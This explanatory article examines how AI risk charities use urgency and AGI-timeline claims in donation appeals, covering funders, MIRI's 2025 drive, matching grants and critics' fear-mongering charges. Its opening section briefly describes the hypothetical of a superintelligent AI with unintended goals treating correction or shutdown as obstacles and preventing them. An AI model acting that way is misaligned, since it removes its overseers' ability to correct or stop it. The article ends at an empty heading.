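# Urgency and short-timeline claims in AI risk donation appeals

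## AI risk charities, their donors and the forecasts they cite

AI risk charities are nonprofits that work to lower the chance that advanced artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe. Some pay for research, some lobby governments and some organise street protests. Many ask the public for money, often claiming that dangerous AI may be only a few years away and that donors should therefore give soon.

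Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly all the mental work people do, though definitions vary. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, defines it more strictly as AI that is more capable than humans at any cognitive task. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future.

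### What the charities fear and what they pay for

The central fear is loss of control. Developers train modern AI systems on data and reward the behaviour they want, rather than writing the rules by hand, and they have no reliable way to tell what goals a system has learned. A system could therefore behave well in training and still end up with aims its makers never intended. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, issued in 2025 by the field's largest funder, describes this as the risk that AI systems "might pursue goals that no one gave them". People can notice this fault in a weak system and retrain it, but a superintelligent system might treat correction or shutdown as an obstacle to its aims and be able to prevent either, in which case people would get no second attempt.

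Some critics call all this speculative. Campos and Schiff raise the related difficulty that some of the feared events haven't happened yet, so nobody can study them, and the charities get little feedback on whether their strategies work. This matters for fundraising because donors to an AI risk charity have much less to check than donors to a malaria charity, who can ask how many nets it handed out and how many children fell ill. AI risk donors have to rely more on the charity's account of what is coming and when.

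AI risk charities raise money for different kinds of work. In *Help us mitigate AI risks*, the Center for AI Safety asks for donations to fund technical research, bring more researchers into the field and advise governments. It supports the request by noting that AI experts have compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics or nuclear war. PauseAI, a protest group that began with volunteers and became a registered foundation in February 2024, lists more modest expenses, including volunteer stipends, small project grants, local chapters, hall rental, catering and travel. It reports more than 15 protests in seven countries. Neither group names a year for the arrival of AGI in these donation requests, so not all appeals rely on a short deadline. Others do use time pressure, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) fundraiser at the end of 2025.

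MIRI is also where much of the field began. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, as the Singularity Institute, to speed up the arrival of AGI. According to Campos and Schiff, it turned to the dangers of AI in 2005, after its staff concluded that a superintelligence could do great harm. A small group of private donors paid for the early work, with the investor Peter Thiel as lead donor, and MIRI still appears to rely on a few donors. Campos and Schiff describe the project as elite-led, unlike the climate and animal welfare movements, which built broad public support early on.

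### Who pays

The best current figures are in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running list kept by the online donation platform Manifund and last updated on 1 November. Many are best guesses from public information, and some money appears in two rows because one funder gives through another.

| Funder | Where the money comes from | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | $409m | $1bn |
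| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | Mostly wealthy donors whom it advises | $60m | $200m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz | $35m | $64m |
| Manifund | Donors on its open platform | $6m | $8m |
| Transformative AI Fund, formerly the Long-Term Future Fund | Public donations and grants | $1.2m | $4m |

Together with the seven other funders in the list, these rows add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, more than three times as much. Coefficient Giving supplies roughly 72 per cent of the 2025 total and 54 per cent of the 2026 total. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that it began as a vehicle for giving away Moskovitz's Facebook fortune and changed its name from Open Philanthropy in November 2025. By comparison, *Announcing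 Trace*, the launch notice for Manifund's grants database, puts all the AI safety funding it has tracked since 2003 at $2.8 billion, some of it estimated.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is smaller, and not all of its money goes to AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts AI's share of that year's round at 86 per cent. The fund is also less independent of the largest funder than it used to be. Of the $63 million recommended in its main 2026 round, Tallinn is paying $34 million and Moskovitz $29 million. Judging by recent grants, the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest AI models, does not belong with these two as a major funder, though it is often listed with them. Manifund leaves it out of the main table and counts eight grants in 2025, worth $7.08 million.

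A few dozen people decide where most of this money goes. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) guessed that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this job and together direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Most of the large funding pools are also closed to people of ordinary means. Coefficient Giving is recruiting co-funders who give more than $250,000 a year, Longview's private funds start at $100,000, and Lightcone Commons, a grant round launched in July 2026, is for donors who see some real chance of giving at least $50,000.

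That leaves individual donors with the open funds and the charities' own appeals. Manifund does not report individuals' gifts separately, so their share of funding has to be estimated. Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, which took gifts of any size and is now closing, received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, or about $690 each. Together with all of that year's giving through Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, this comes to $8.7 million, about 1.5 per cent of the 2025 total. That sum overstates what small donors gave through these funds, since one professional fund accounted for $1.75 million of Manifund's $6 million. But it leaves out gifts made directly to charities such as MIRI or PauseAI, which do not appear in tables of funders. The true share is probably a few per cent, with a wide margin of error. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution,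 announced in July 2026, was more than a hundred times what the 2,171 Longview donors gave.

### What the Anthropic listing has changed

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public on 18 November 2026 at a price that valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Many of its staff have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct giving to where it does the most good and has long funded AI safety. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes 2026) describes three sources of charitable money. The company has put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $74 billion a few days after the listing, into its own fund. About half the staff take part in a share-donation scheme, with pledges worth an estimated $23 billion, and the company adds up to three shares for each one they give. The seven founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity, about $112 billion at the listing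 price, though Anthropic's filing describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

Very little of this money has reached any charity. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that staff could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day of trading. But many of the 5,300 employees cannot sell or give away most of their holdings until spring 2027, according to Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, and the founders may have to wait until late that year. It is also unclear where the money will go. The nonprofits Pollard found preparing for it work on global poverty and wild animal welfare, and neither he nor Canelakes gives a figure for AI safety.

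As of early December 2026, the listing has changed expectations about funding far more than it has changed who gives. If a tenth of the staff pledges went to AI safety, the field would receive $2.3 billion before the company's match, more than all the funders on Manifund's list expect to give in 2026. Such gifts would also make "individual donor" a less informative category, since it would cover both an Anthropic engineer who gives $5 million after reading a charity's appeal and a teacher who gives $50. The share of funding from individuals could rise from a few per cent to more than half with no increase in small donations. The field's income would also depend on the share price of a company building the technology the field warns about. At least one funder, the Astralis Foundation, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

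### What a timeline claims

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. It is best given as probabilities across a range of years, because a single year doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. People call a timeline short when it puts much of the probability within about five years.

Take an invented forecaster who, at the end of 2026, gives AGI a 15 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 50 per cent by the end of 2032 and 80 per cent by the end of 2045. The other 20 per cent covers every later date, and the possibility that it never comes. Suppose she fills in the early years like this:

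| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 10% | 15% |
| 2029 | 11% | 26% |
| 2030 | 9% | 35% |
| 2031 | 8% | 43% |
| 2032 | 7% | 50% |

The yearly chance keeps falling after 2032. Her median date, by which she thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, is the end of 2032. Her most likely single year is 2029. The median is later because the probability peaks early and then declines over decades. She has no average date because she gives some probability to AGI never arriving.

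A fundraiser who wants to be truthful can take several sentences from this forecast. The first, "AGI could arrive within two years," is true, and to most readers it sounds like an emergency. It would be just as true if the forecaster had said 1 per cent instead of 15, because "could" only rules out zero. It also omits the 85 per cent chance that AGI does not arrive in those two years.

Another is "The most likely year for AGI is 2029." A reader will probably hear a prediction that AGI will arrive in 2029, but the forecaster gives that year an 11 per cent chance. If 2029 ends without AGI, a donor who remembers only the sentence will think that a prediction failed, although the forecaster gave that outcome a 74 per cent chance.

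A fundraiser can also write "There is an even chance of AGI by 2032." This is the most informative of these wordings because it gives both a probability and a date, and it leaves readers thinking of about six years instead of two or three. It tends to omit the other half of the forecast, including the one-in-five chance that AGI will still not have arrived by 2045, a figure that would do little to persuade donors.

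Published appeals are usually vaguer than these forecasts. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2025 that many of the people who study or build AI "expect we'll have human-level AI within a decade". "Expect" suggests a probability above one half, which would put the median at 2035 or sooner, but the sentence includes no explicit probability, no count of the people who hold this view and no definition of "human-level". The definition matters because a forecaster using Campos and Schiff's, under which AI must beat people at every cognitive task, should give later dates than one whose definition covers only roughly all mental work, even if they agree about everything else.

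Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are also separate from forecasts of whether it will cause a disaster. Suppose the invented forecaster thinks that AGI has a 10 per cent chance of leading to human extinction. Her chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2028 and goes on to cause extinction is then 15 per cent of 10 per cent, or 1.5 per cent. That is still an appalling risk, and plenty of people would give money to lower it. But someone who reads "AGI could arrive within two years" in a letter about extinction may mistake the chance of AGI for the chance of extinction. Some real forecasts have also been far too early, and others too late.

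People disagree about whether groups that warn of AI catastrophe should tell potential donors that time is short. Critics say such appeals raise money through fear and weaken trust in later warnings, especially when a predicted date passes and nothing has happened. Defenders say that people who sincerely believe time is short should say so, and that a calmer appeal would mislead donors.

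## Four meanings of "urgent" in a donation appeal

A charity that calls its appeal urgent may mean that the danger is near, that the chance to prevent it is closing, that the charity is running out of money, or that an offer to donors ends on a certain date. Appeals often don't distinguish these meanings, but any one can be true while the other three are false, and a donor has to check each in a different way.

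"The danger is near" is a claim about timelines. If a charity writes that AGI will arrive by 2028, the claim is wrong if AGI hasn't arrived when 2028 ends. If it writes only that AGI "could" arrive by then, a donor has to ask what probability the charity means and whether well-informed forecasters would agree.

"The chance to prevent it is closing" means that a gift made later would achieve much less than the same gift made now. That may be because AGI is near, but it may also be because a government is about to write a law or a new research field is about to settle on its questions. The chance can therefore be closing even if AGI is decades away, and it can still lie in the future when AGI is near, for instance if politicians will act only after an accident. The claim is hard to settle even years afterwards, because nobody can observe what the same gift would have achieved at a different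 time. Before giving, a donor can at least ask what event will close the chance, and when.

A charity can prove the claim "We are running out of money" with a couple of figures. Its runway, the number of months it can keep operating, is its cash plus any income it can count on, divided by its monthly spending. The claim is true if the runway is short and nobody else is about to step in. It is false, or at least stretched, if the charity has enough money for a year and wants enough for two.

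"Urgent" can refer to an offer deadline, which depends only on the calendar. The claim of urgency is true if someone who gives a day late loses something, such as a matching gift or a tax deduction for the year just ended. It is false if the charity quietly extends the drive or the matching donor pays regardless.

### MIRI's drive of December 2025

MIRI (2025) asked for $6 million by midnight on 31 December 2025 in its first fundraiser in six years. It hoped for $4.4 million from donors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had promised to match the first $1.6 million of that.

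MIRI did not say when superintelligence would arrive. It quoted a passage from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. MIRI added that the leading companies are "explicitly rushing to create superintelligence", and most readers will conclude that the danger is near. It also said, with a hedge, that a chance was closing, writing that "the next few years may be an especially important window of opportunity".

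MIRI was candid about its finances. It expected to finish 2025 with $10 million in reserve, and its median budget for 2026 was $8 million. The reserve would therefore last fifteen months without new donations, or twelve if spending reached the $10 million at the top of its projections. The $6 million fundraising target came from a goal of holding two years' budget, $16 million, in reserve. Donors could tell from the appeal that MIRI was not about to close, and only the offer ended on 31 December.

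According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), the drive brought in $1,802,437 from about 350 donors. That earned the whole match and made a total of $3.4 million, or 57 per cent of the target. Progress was slow at first. Partway through December an onlooker projected the pace so far and expected donors to reach only about $368,000 by the close. Then the money arrived:

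| Period | Donations, without the match | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before 25 December | $514,853 | 29% |
| 25 to 30 December | $705,157 | 39% |
| 31 December | $582,427 | 32% |

So 71 per cent came on or after Christmas Day, and the final day alone brought in more than all the weeks before Christmas.

Neither the danger nor MIRI's window of opportunity changed between 24 and 31 December, so neither can explain why the money came when it did. Several other things could. The match, the drive and the American tax year were all about to end, and many people give at the end of December out of habit. Donors could also see from the running total that MIRI might lose much of the match. These possible causes fell within the same few days, and MIRI's figures cannot separate one from another.

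They also cannot show why people gave at all. Some donors may have decided early in the month because they believed what MIRI said about superintelligence, then waited until the deadline on the 31st to give. In that case the deadline only delayed their gifts by a few weeks. Others may have meant to give for years and finally did so because there was a deadline. To tell these cases apart, one would have to send the same appeal without the deadline to a similar group of people, as fundraising experiments do.

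The daily totals are also in dollars, not numbers of donors. The average gift was about $5,150, but only about 50 of the 350 donors gave roughly $5,000 or more, so a handful of large gifts could account for much of the jump on the last day. The dates are slightly imprecise. MIRI first counted just over $1.6 million in January, and the total reached $1.8 million after it credited cheques, employer matches and other payments that arrived in early 2026 to December.

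The largest gifts came after every offer had expired. In January an anonymous donor approached MIRI and gave $2.9 million to complete the target, and shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. Together they gave about seven times as much as the 350 donors in December combined, and MIRI reported that its reserves had roughly tripled. Neither gift depended on a match or a deadline, so if urgency moved the two donors, it was urgency about AI, though the missed target may have helped prompt the anonymous donor's gift.

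### When a match is a real condition

Most people who read that a donor will match their gift think their $100 becomes $200. This is true only if the matching donor would otherwise have kept the money. If that donor has already decided to give the full sum regardless, a $100 gift adds only $100.

MIRI's grant was conditional on a match. MIRI told donors that it would "only receive the grant funds if it can be matched", and a part-time worker at the Survival and Flourishing Fund wrote during the drive that any unmatched money would go back to Jaan Tallinn. The same person guessed that if MIRI had not asked for a match, the fund would have given it less, but not a lot less. If that guess is right, MIRI agreed to put at risk a grant that it would mostly have received anyway. The fund had its own reason to encourage this, since raising matching money shows that other donors also think well of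 a charity.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund introduced the scheme in the round described in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The charity chooses the closing date from a list that runs from 31 December to the end of the following September. In *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, the fund advises applicants that an earlier deadline "can provide more urgency for potential donors", while a later one leaves more time to reach the target. MIRI chose the earliest date, 31 December. The deadline was binding once MIRI had picked it, but it was a fundraising decision, and MIRI could have chosen a date nine months later.

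Even a match that is really conditional rarely doubles the value of a gift. The value also depends on the chance, p, that the drive would otherwise end below the cap, and on the value, r, of whatever the matching donor would do with the money instead, compared with the same sum in the charity's hands. Each dollar is then worth 1 + p(1 − r) dollars to the cause. Suppose a donor on Christmas Eve, when the drive had raised $515,000, thought it as likely as not that MIRI would fall short of $1.6 million, and expected Tallinn to spend the returned money on other AI safety work 80 per cent as good as MIRI's. Her $100 would then be worth about $110. It would be worth $200 only if she were sure that the drive would fall short and that the returned money would do no good. The fund's budget is flexible, so some of the returned money might have gone unspent for a while, which would raise the figure.

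Donors gave $202,437 more than the match required. MIRI would still have received all of Tallinn's matching money if any one gift smaller than that had not been made, though nobody could have known this on Christmas Eve.

MIRI's summer fundraiser of 2015 shows what the other kind of match might look like. Soares (2015), then MIRI's executive director, told readers that there would be no match that year because the large donors who normally put up matching funds were giving to the drive directly. If they were willing to give unconditionally, a match in their names would have been at least partly presentation. Donors can find out which kind of match a charity is offering by asking what will happen to the matching money if the drive falls short.

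### Groups that were short of money

In November 2024, PauseAI US, which has separate leadership from the protest group PauseAI, made an urgency claim of the arithmetical kind. It had received nothing in the main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and wrote that it was "only fully-funded through the end of 2024" (PauseAI US, 2024). It asked for $150,000, mostly for salaries, to carry it to the middle of 2025. The appeal gave no date for AGI, but its largest publicly visible donor, who gave $90,000 (60 per cent of the sum requested), wrote that only efforts of this kind, if they won a global moratorium, would let humanity survive "the next 5-10 years".

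The group did not close at the end of the year. PauseAI US obtained its own charitable status and moved its fundraising to other platforms. By late 2025 it had three staff and a projected budget of $440,000, and its director, Holly Elmore, was trying to raise $1 million for 2026, more than two years' spending at that rate. She wanted the money partly as runway and partly to hire. The group had earlier asked for money to survive and was now asking for money to grow. Its standing donation page, *Donate to help pause AI*, has the headline "Help Us Pause AI Before It's Too Late" and gives no year, target or funding gap. The headline implies that the danger is near and time to act is running out, but because it sets no date, no later event can show it to be wrong.

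The Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group in Washington, was in worse trouble. In May 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote that it would have to shut down unless it raised more money within 30 days. It had about $150,000 in cash and spent $133,000 a month, nearly all of it on pay and health insurance for ten people. Eight funders had turned him down that year. The grants he still hoped for would arrive between summer and the end of the year, if at all. He saw no way to shrink the group, because two lobbyists were already covering 535 members of Congress and some 250 committees and subcommittees.

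Green-Lowe's group needed cash immediately, but he wrote that its mission would probably take longer than most projects that effective altruists fund, and that Congress might do nothing for years. He expected Congress to turn to AI suddenly, perhaps after a disaster, and argued that advocates needed a bill and relationships ready beforehand. He thought the movement had wasted one such opening in spring 2023 because it had neither.

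The Center closed. The claim that it was running out of money was true, and a donor could have checked it against the published figures, but that did not settle whether the group was worth saving. A former staff member later gave several reasons for the closure, including funders who set too high a bar for advocacy and the group's own mistakes, above all hiring too fast.

A true emergency can also be a poor moment for a small gift. At $133,000 a month, a $1,000 donation kept the Center open for about five and a half hours. It achieved more only if enough other people also gave, and some readers said at the time that they feared their money would go to a group that closed anyway. Manifund addresses this problem by collecting donors' money only if a project reaches its minimum, but the Center's only appeal there was for one project on chemical and biological risks. When readers asked why the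 Center had waited so long to appeal to the public, Green-Lowe answered that doing so was a last resort after institutional money had unexpectedly dried up.

Other groups claim much less urgency. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, sought $3.9 million in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), or $2.4 million just to stay at its current size. It had money until mid-December 2026, and new gifts would extend this to June 2027 and pay for more researchers. Its most urgent claim was that it was in the middle of a hiring round with strong applicants, so money "could be unusually helpful at the moment". This is a modest claim about a closing opportunity, and a donor could check it by asking how many people the group would hire with and without the money. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025), which works on the worst outcomes advanced AI could cause, asked for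 $400,000 to expand in 2026 and keep twelve months of reserves. It set no deadline and mentioned no shortage, so there is no date by which to judge its appeal.

| Group | When it asked | Runway at the time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy | May 2025 | About 1 month | Closed |
| PauseAI US | November 2024 | About 6 weeks | Carried on, and sought $1m for 2026 |
| Forethought | Late 2025 | About 12 months | Its funded period ends in mid-December 2026 |
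| MIRI | December 2025 | About 15 months | Raised $3.4m with the match, then $12.9m more |

The tone of an appeal is a poor guide to a charity's finances or its AI timelines. Forethought had less funding runway than MIRI but wrote far more calmly. At Forethought's launch, its founders wrote that AGI might come soon and put the most likely date for mostly automated AI research two to eight years away, but they left this out of the fundraising page. MIRI's main work is now to raise an alarm, and its fundraising page has the same tone as the rest of its output.

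### Windows of opportunity

Soares's 2015 appeal is the clearest case of urgency based on a closing opportunity rather than a near danger. He wrote that "this is a critical moment in the field of AI" and that "time is of the essence", but also that most top researchers expected software to rival and surpass human intelligence "sometime this century", which could have meant a wait of 85 years. In January 2015, a conference in Puerto Rico had brought safety researchers together with leading AI scientists. An open letter followed, then $11.2 million in grants, most of it from Elon Musk. Soares feared that this attention and momentum might fade within a few years, or that people might direct it to drones and driverless cars, and he expected gifts to MIRI in 2015 to go much further than gifts several years later.

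The appeal set five targets, from $250,000 to $6 million, and described what MIRI would do at each. It raised $631,957 from 263 donors, which made it MIRI's largest drive at that time. This passed the second target, at which MIRI planned to grow to ten core researchers within a year.

The momentum did not fade, and by 2025 the field was receiving hundreds of millions of dollars a year. This does not refute Soares, who had said only that it might fade and could fairly reply that early gifts helped sustain it. There is evidence for and against his firmer claim that money would do more in 2015 than later. MIRI had three researchers in 2015, and the field was tiny, so each new researcher made a large difference. But around 2022 MIRI turned from technical research to warning the public and governments, so the programme those donors had paid to expand was no longer its main hope. When MIRI wrote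 of a window again in 2025, it meant the chance for governments to agree to stop the race to superintelligence. A donor who remembers both appeals may feel that the same window has been closing for ten years, although the appeals referred to different windows.

In 2025 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum gave nearly the opposite reason for haste, that AI investment might crash. The writer argued that AI companies were losing billions of dollars, and that American tariffs might cause a recession that drove away their customers and investors. While the companies were temporarily weak, protest groups, unions and data-rights campaigners could win restrictions that had been out of reach. Organising takes a long time, so the writer urged donors to fund many such groups before the crash, since money given after it began would come too late. The writer said this opportunity would soon open and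 then close. The argument needed no forecast of AGI, and it fitted best with a low opinion of current AI.

No crash had come by early December 2026, and investors had just bought into Anthropic's listing. The forum writer set no date, so the prediction has not failed, but a donor who gave in 2025 to prepare for an imminent collapse has been waiting more than a year. Some people still take the idea seriously. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen 2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent reported that Anthropic's model Claude put the chance at 10 per cent, and said their own guess would have been higher. Chen also noted that much AI safety funding depends on those same companies, through their staff, the OpenAI Foundation and probably the fortunes of Tallinn and Moskovitz. A crash would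 therefore leave donors with less money just when the forum writer wanted the groups to act, which strengthens the case for funding the groups early or for the groups to build up reserves. Another respondent thought the loss might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be less useful if AI had stalled.

On 25 November 2026, Vael Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, urged donors to move even faster. Gates's stated reason was that the window of opportunity to slow down AI "is likely short", and Gates wrote that more money would be useful "in terms of weeks, not months". Gates also implied that the danger is near, since nobody would need to slow AI within weeks if it were decades from doing serious harm. Gates described a shortage of money too, though a less severe one than the Center for AI Policy's, arguing that years of thin funding had made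 grassroots groups too cautious to act on their ambitions.

Gates founded one such group, Humans in Control, and disclosed this. Most of the post's descriptions of other groups came from the groups themselves, and Gates warned that nobody had independently verified them. The argument for "weeks" is that donors take time to move money and groups take time to turn it into results. That is a good reason to start early, but it does not by itself justify a figure in weeks. If a grant takes six months to have any effect, giving it four weeks later delays the effect by four weeks, which matters greatly only if the window shuts at about that time. The phrase "likely short" does not specify when the window will shut or what would shut it. The post was ten days old on 5 December 2026. The fairest test will be whether groups that received money that month achieved something that the same money could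 not have bought in the spring.

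## The charge of raising money through fear

Critics often accuse AI risk charities of raising money through fear, and they may mean any of three things. The profiteering accusation is that charities issue warnings they don't believe because alarm brings in money. The manipulation accusation is that charities, even if they believe their warnings, appeal to donors' fear instead of their judgment. The selection argument is that money and attention go to whoever sounds most alarmed, so the field grows more alarming over the years even if everyone in it is honest. Evidence for one accusation may not support the others. A charity director who sincerely expects a catastrophe isn't profiteering, but she could still write a manipulative letter, and funders may have picked her because she was so frightened.

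### Profiteering

David William Silva, who writes a newsletter, made this accusation bluntly in a review of *The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary that interviews Yudkowsky and other people who expect disaster. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and one of the field's most persistent critics, quoted Silva with approval. In the passage that Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, reproduced, Silva argued roughly as follows:

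1. Anyone who predicts human extinction from AI needs extraordinary evidence, and the people who predict it have none.
2. They know that they have none.
3. Alarm wins over more people than it puts off, and the believers "are a market".
4. So they keep raising the alarm because it is profitable.

The weak point in Silva's charge is the claim about what the fundraisers know. People often sincerely believe things on thin evidence, and Silva offered no private message or unguarded remark to show that the fundraisers don't believe their own claims. What is known of their private talk suggests that they do. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that in September 2026 millions of people were alarmed to discover that leading AI researchers routinely debate the odds of human extinction, and that some put the chance of catastrophe at 10 or 20 per cent or higher. Researchers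 who were only performing for the public would be unlikely to hold this debate where the public didn't notice it. Most of them don't raise money for charities, though, so this is better evidence that researchers are sincerely worried than that any particular fundraiser is.

Silva singled out the line "my kids won't live to see middle age" as pure performance. But Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, described hearing much the same from people with nothing to sell. Valentine has belonged since 2011 to the community around LessWrong, the web forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place. Members ask whether it is ethical to have children who may not grow up, and some see no point in saving for retirement. Valentine thinks this mood is unhealthy and wants it to change. If Valentine is right, the problem is that people really are this afraid, whereas Silva complained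 that the fear was an act.

Weiss-Blatt's own reporting includes another case that fits the charge poorly. Stop AI, a San Francisco-area protest group whose slogans include "AI Will Kill Us All", had four full-time members and no billionaire backing. One founder had stayed in a homeless shelter for four months, and the other went on hunger strike for 30 days outside Anthropic's office. In November 2025 the group expelled the founder who had stayed in the shelter, saying that he had renounced nonviolence and assaulted a member who refused him access to its funds, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. Weiss-Blatt blamed doom rhetoric for radicalising him. That is a serious accusation against people who use such rhetoric, but it only makes sense if some of their listeners believe it.

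Most of the money comes from a few wealthy funders, which doesn't fit a business built on frightening small donors. Moskovitz's single gift to MIRI in early 2026 was more than five times what its 350 or so December donors had given together. The Center for AI Policy spent about $160,000 a year for each of its ten staff, health insurance included, and then went under. A critic can coherently answer that frightening one billionaire raises more than frightening a thousand teachers, but the victims would then be people like Moskovitz and Tallinn, who can pay professionals to examine a charity's claims before they give.

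A cynical fundraiser might also have chosen a more effective message than extinction. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher who thinks extinction warnings are science fiction, described a large British study of alarming messages about AI in his newsletter letter *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*. Warnings of extinction largely failed, while warnings about warfare and environmental damage worked better, and those about job losses and harm to children moved people to act. Ng wrote that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, but objects to organisations that poll the public for whatever will turn it against AI. If a charity switches its appeals from extinction to child safety after polling, but keeps the same programme, donors have better evidence of cynicism than they would from gloomy appeals alone.

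Ng is also more careful than Silva about motives. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, he listed several ways people gain from spreading fear of AI, including attention, the chance to play saviour and business from the resulting regulations. But he wrote that any one person's motives are "hard to guess", and that he would rather argue about the effects of policies.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

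David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made a different accusation in November 2025. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of billionaires close to effective altruism, who he said had spent $1 billion in "propaganda money" to create that distrust. Unlike Silva, who describes alarm that brings in money, Sacks describes donors paying to spread alarm, so in his account the charities aren't fleecing them.

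Sacks relied on Weiss-Blatt, who has spent years mapping the groups that worry about AI and their donors. Her figure is now much larger than it was in her 2023 Techdirt article, *2023*, which advised readers to "follow the money". The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, has published a far larger figure, which the New York Post reported and Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quoted.

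| Who counted | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Weiss-Blatt in Techdirt, 2023 | $0.5bn | Effective altruist funding since 2014 |
| Weiss-Blatt, as Roytburg reported in 2025 | More than $1bn | Money from a small circle of donors to study or reduce existential risk from AI |
| Weiss-Blatt, October 2026 | Nearly $3bn | Includes projections of future funding |
| Manifund's Trace database | $2.8bn | AI safety funding since 2003, some of it estimated |
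| Bull Moose Project, as quoted by Pixel Envy | $5.9bn, plus $37.8bn pledged | A network of donors around Coefficient Giving |

Weiss-Blatt's latest total is close to Manifund's, although she is a critic of the field and Manifund raises money for it. The two totals may not cover the same things, since hers includes money that funders are only expected to give. Nobody seriously disputes that a great deal of money is involved or that it comes from few people, but they disagree about what it buys.

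Sacks's charge depends on the donors' money having made the public afraid of AI. His evidence was a poll in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. China and the United States differ in too many other ways for that gap to show the effect of one group of donors. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a newsletter on effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which aren't what the billionaires talk about. The British study that Ng described also suggests that the money didn't cause the public's fear. If it had, we would expect people to fear extinction most, since the money was meant to raise concern about that risk.

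Much of the money also goes to work that few people would call propaganda. Weiss-Blatt's map has hundreds of entries, from university laboratories to blogs, which share some language but don't necessarily coordinate. She calls them "top down" rather than grassroots, and she is right about the funding. But a grant for a laboratory to study how models fail doesn't pay for alarm. lukeprog, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, wrote that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks came from dozens of people working behind the scenes for years, and that public argument is a small part of the work needed. This is a funder's account of its own field, so it deserves some skepticism. Weiss-Blatt's better evidence is a $500,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute to the Center for Humane Technology, partly for "messaging cohesion" among groups worried about existential risk.

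Adelstein also replied, correctly, that the agreement of some rich people is no argument against a claim. Who pays for the warnings doesn't change how dangerous AI is. But donors often can't check the warnings and have to take a charity's word for them, and a speaker's interests affect how far that word should be trusted. The funding maps can therefore help donors decide whom to believe, though they can't show that anyone is wrong.

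The critics have interests too. Sacks comes from venture capital and favours light regulation. SFist (2025) reported claims that he had conflicts of interest in his government post, which the White House denied. In September 2026 a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, drew 173 million views, and a wave of attacks on AI safety groups followed. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts with keyword searches and AI tools, identified dozens of accounts and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, all of which spiked after the resignation. Many of the loudest accounts had ties to the White House, the AI industry or political groups working for it, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

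Johnston's method has limits. The spike by itself shows little, since everyone was reacting to the same news. He also searched for accounts pushing the attacks, so he can show who posted a lot but not whether they were coordinating. He found heavy posting from people with no known industry ties, and conceded that the safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism. He is not neutral either, since he runs the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns on AI companies' conduct.

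A later Model Republic investigation, *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, offers stronger evidence of payment (Model Republic also published Johnston's analysis). It concluded that more than 80 influencers had probably taken money to promote articles favourable to the AI industry, some of them attacks on "AI doomers", and that most never disclosed it. One post that did disclose it named Build American AI, which has links to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group's director has complained to the New York Post about a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism". These findings don't clear the charities, but a donor who discounts their warnings because of who pays for them should discount many of the attacks for the same reason.

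### Companies that advertise danger

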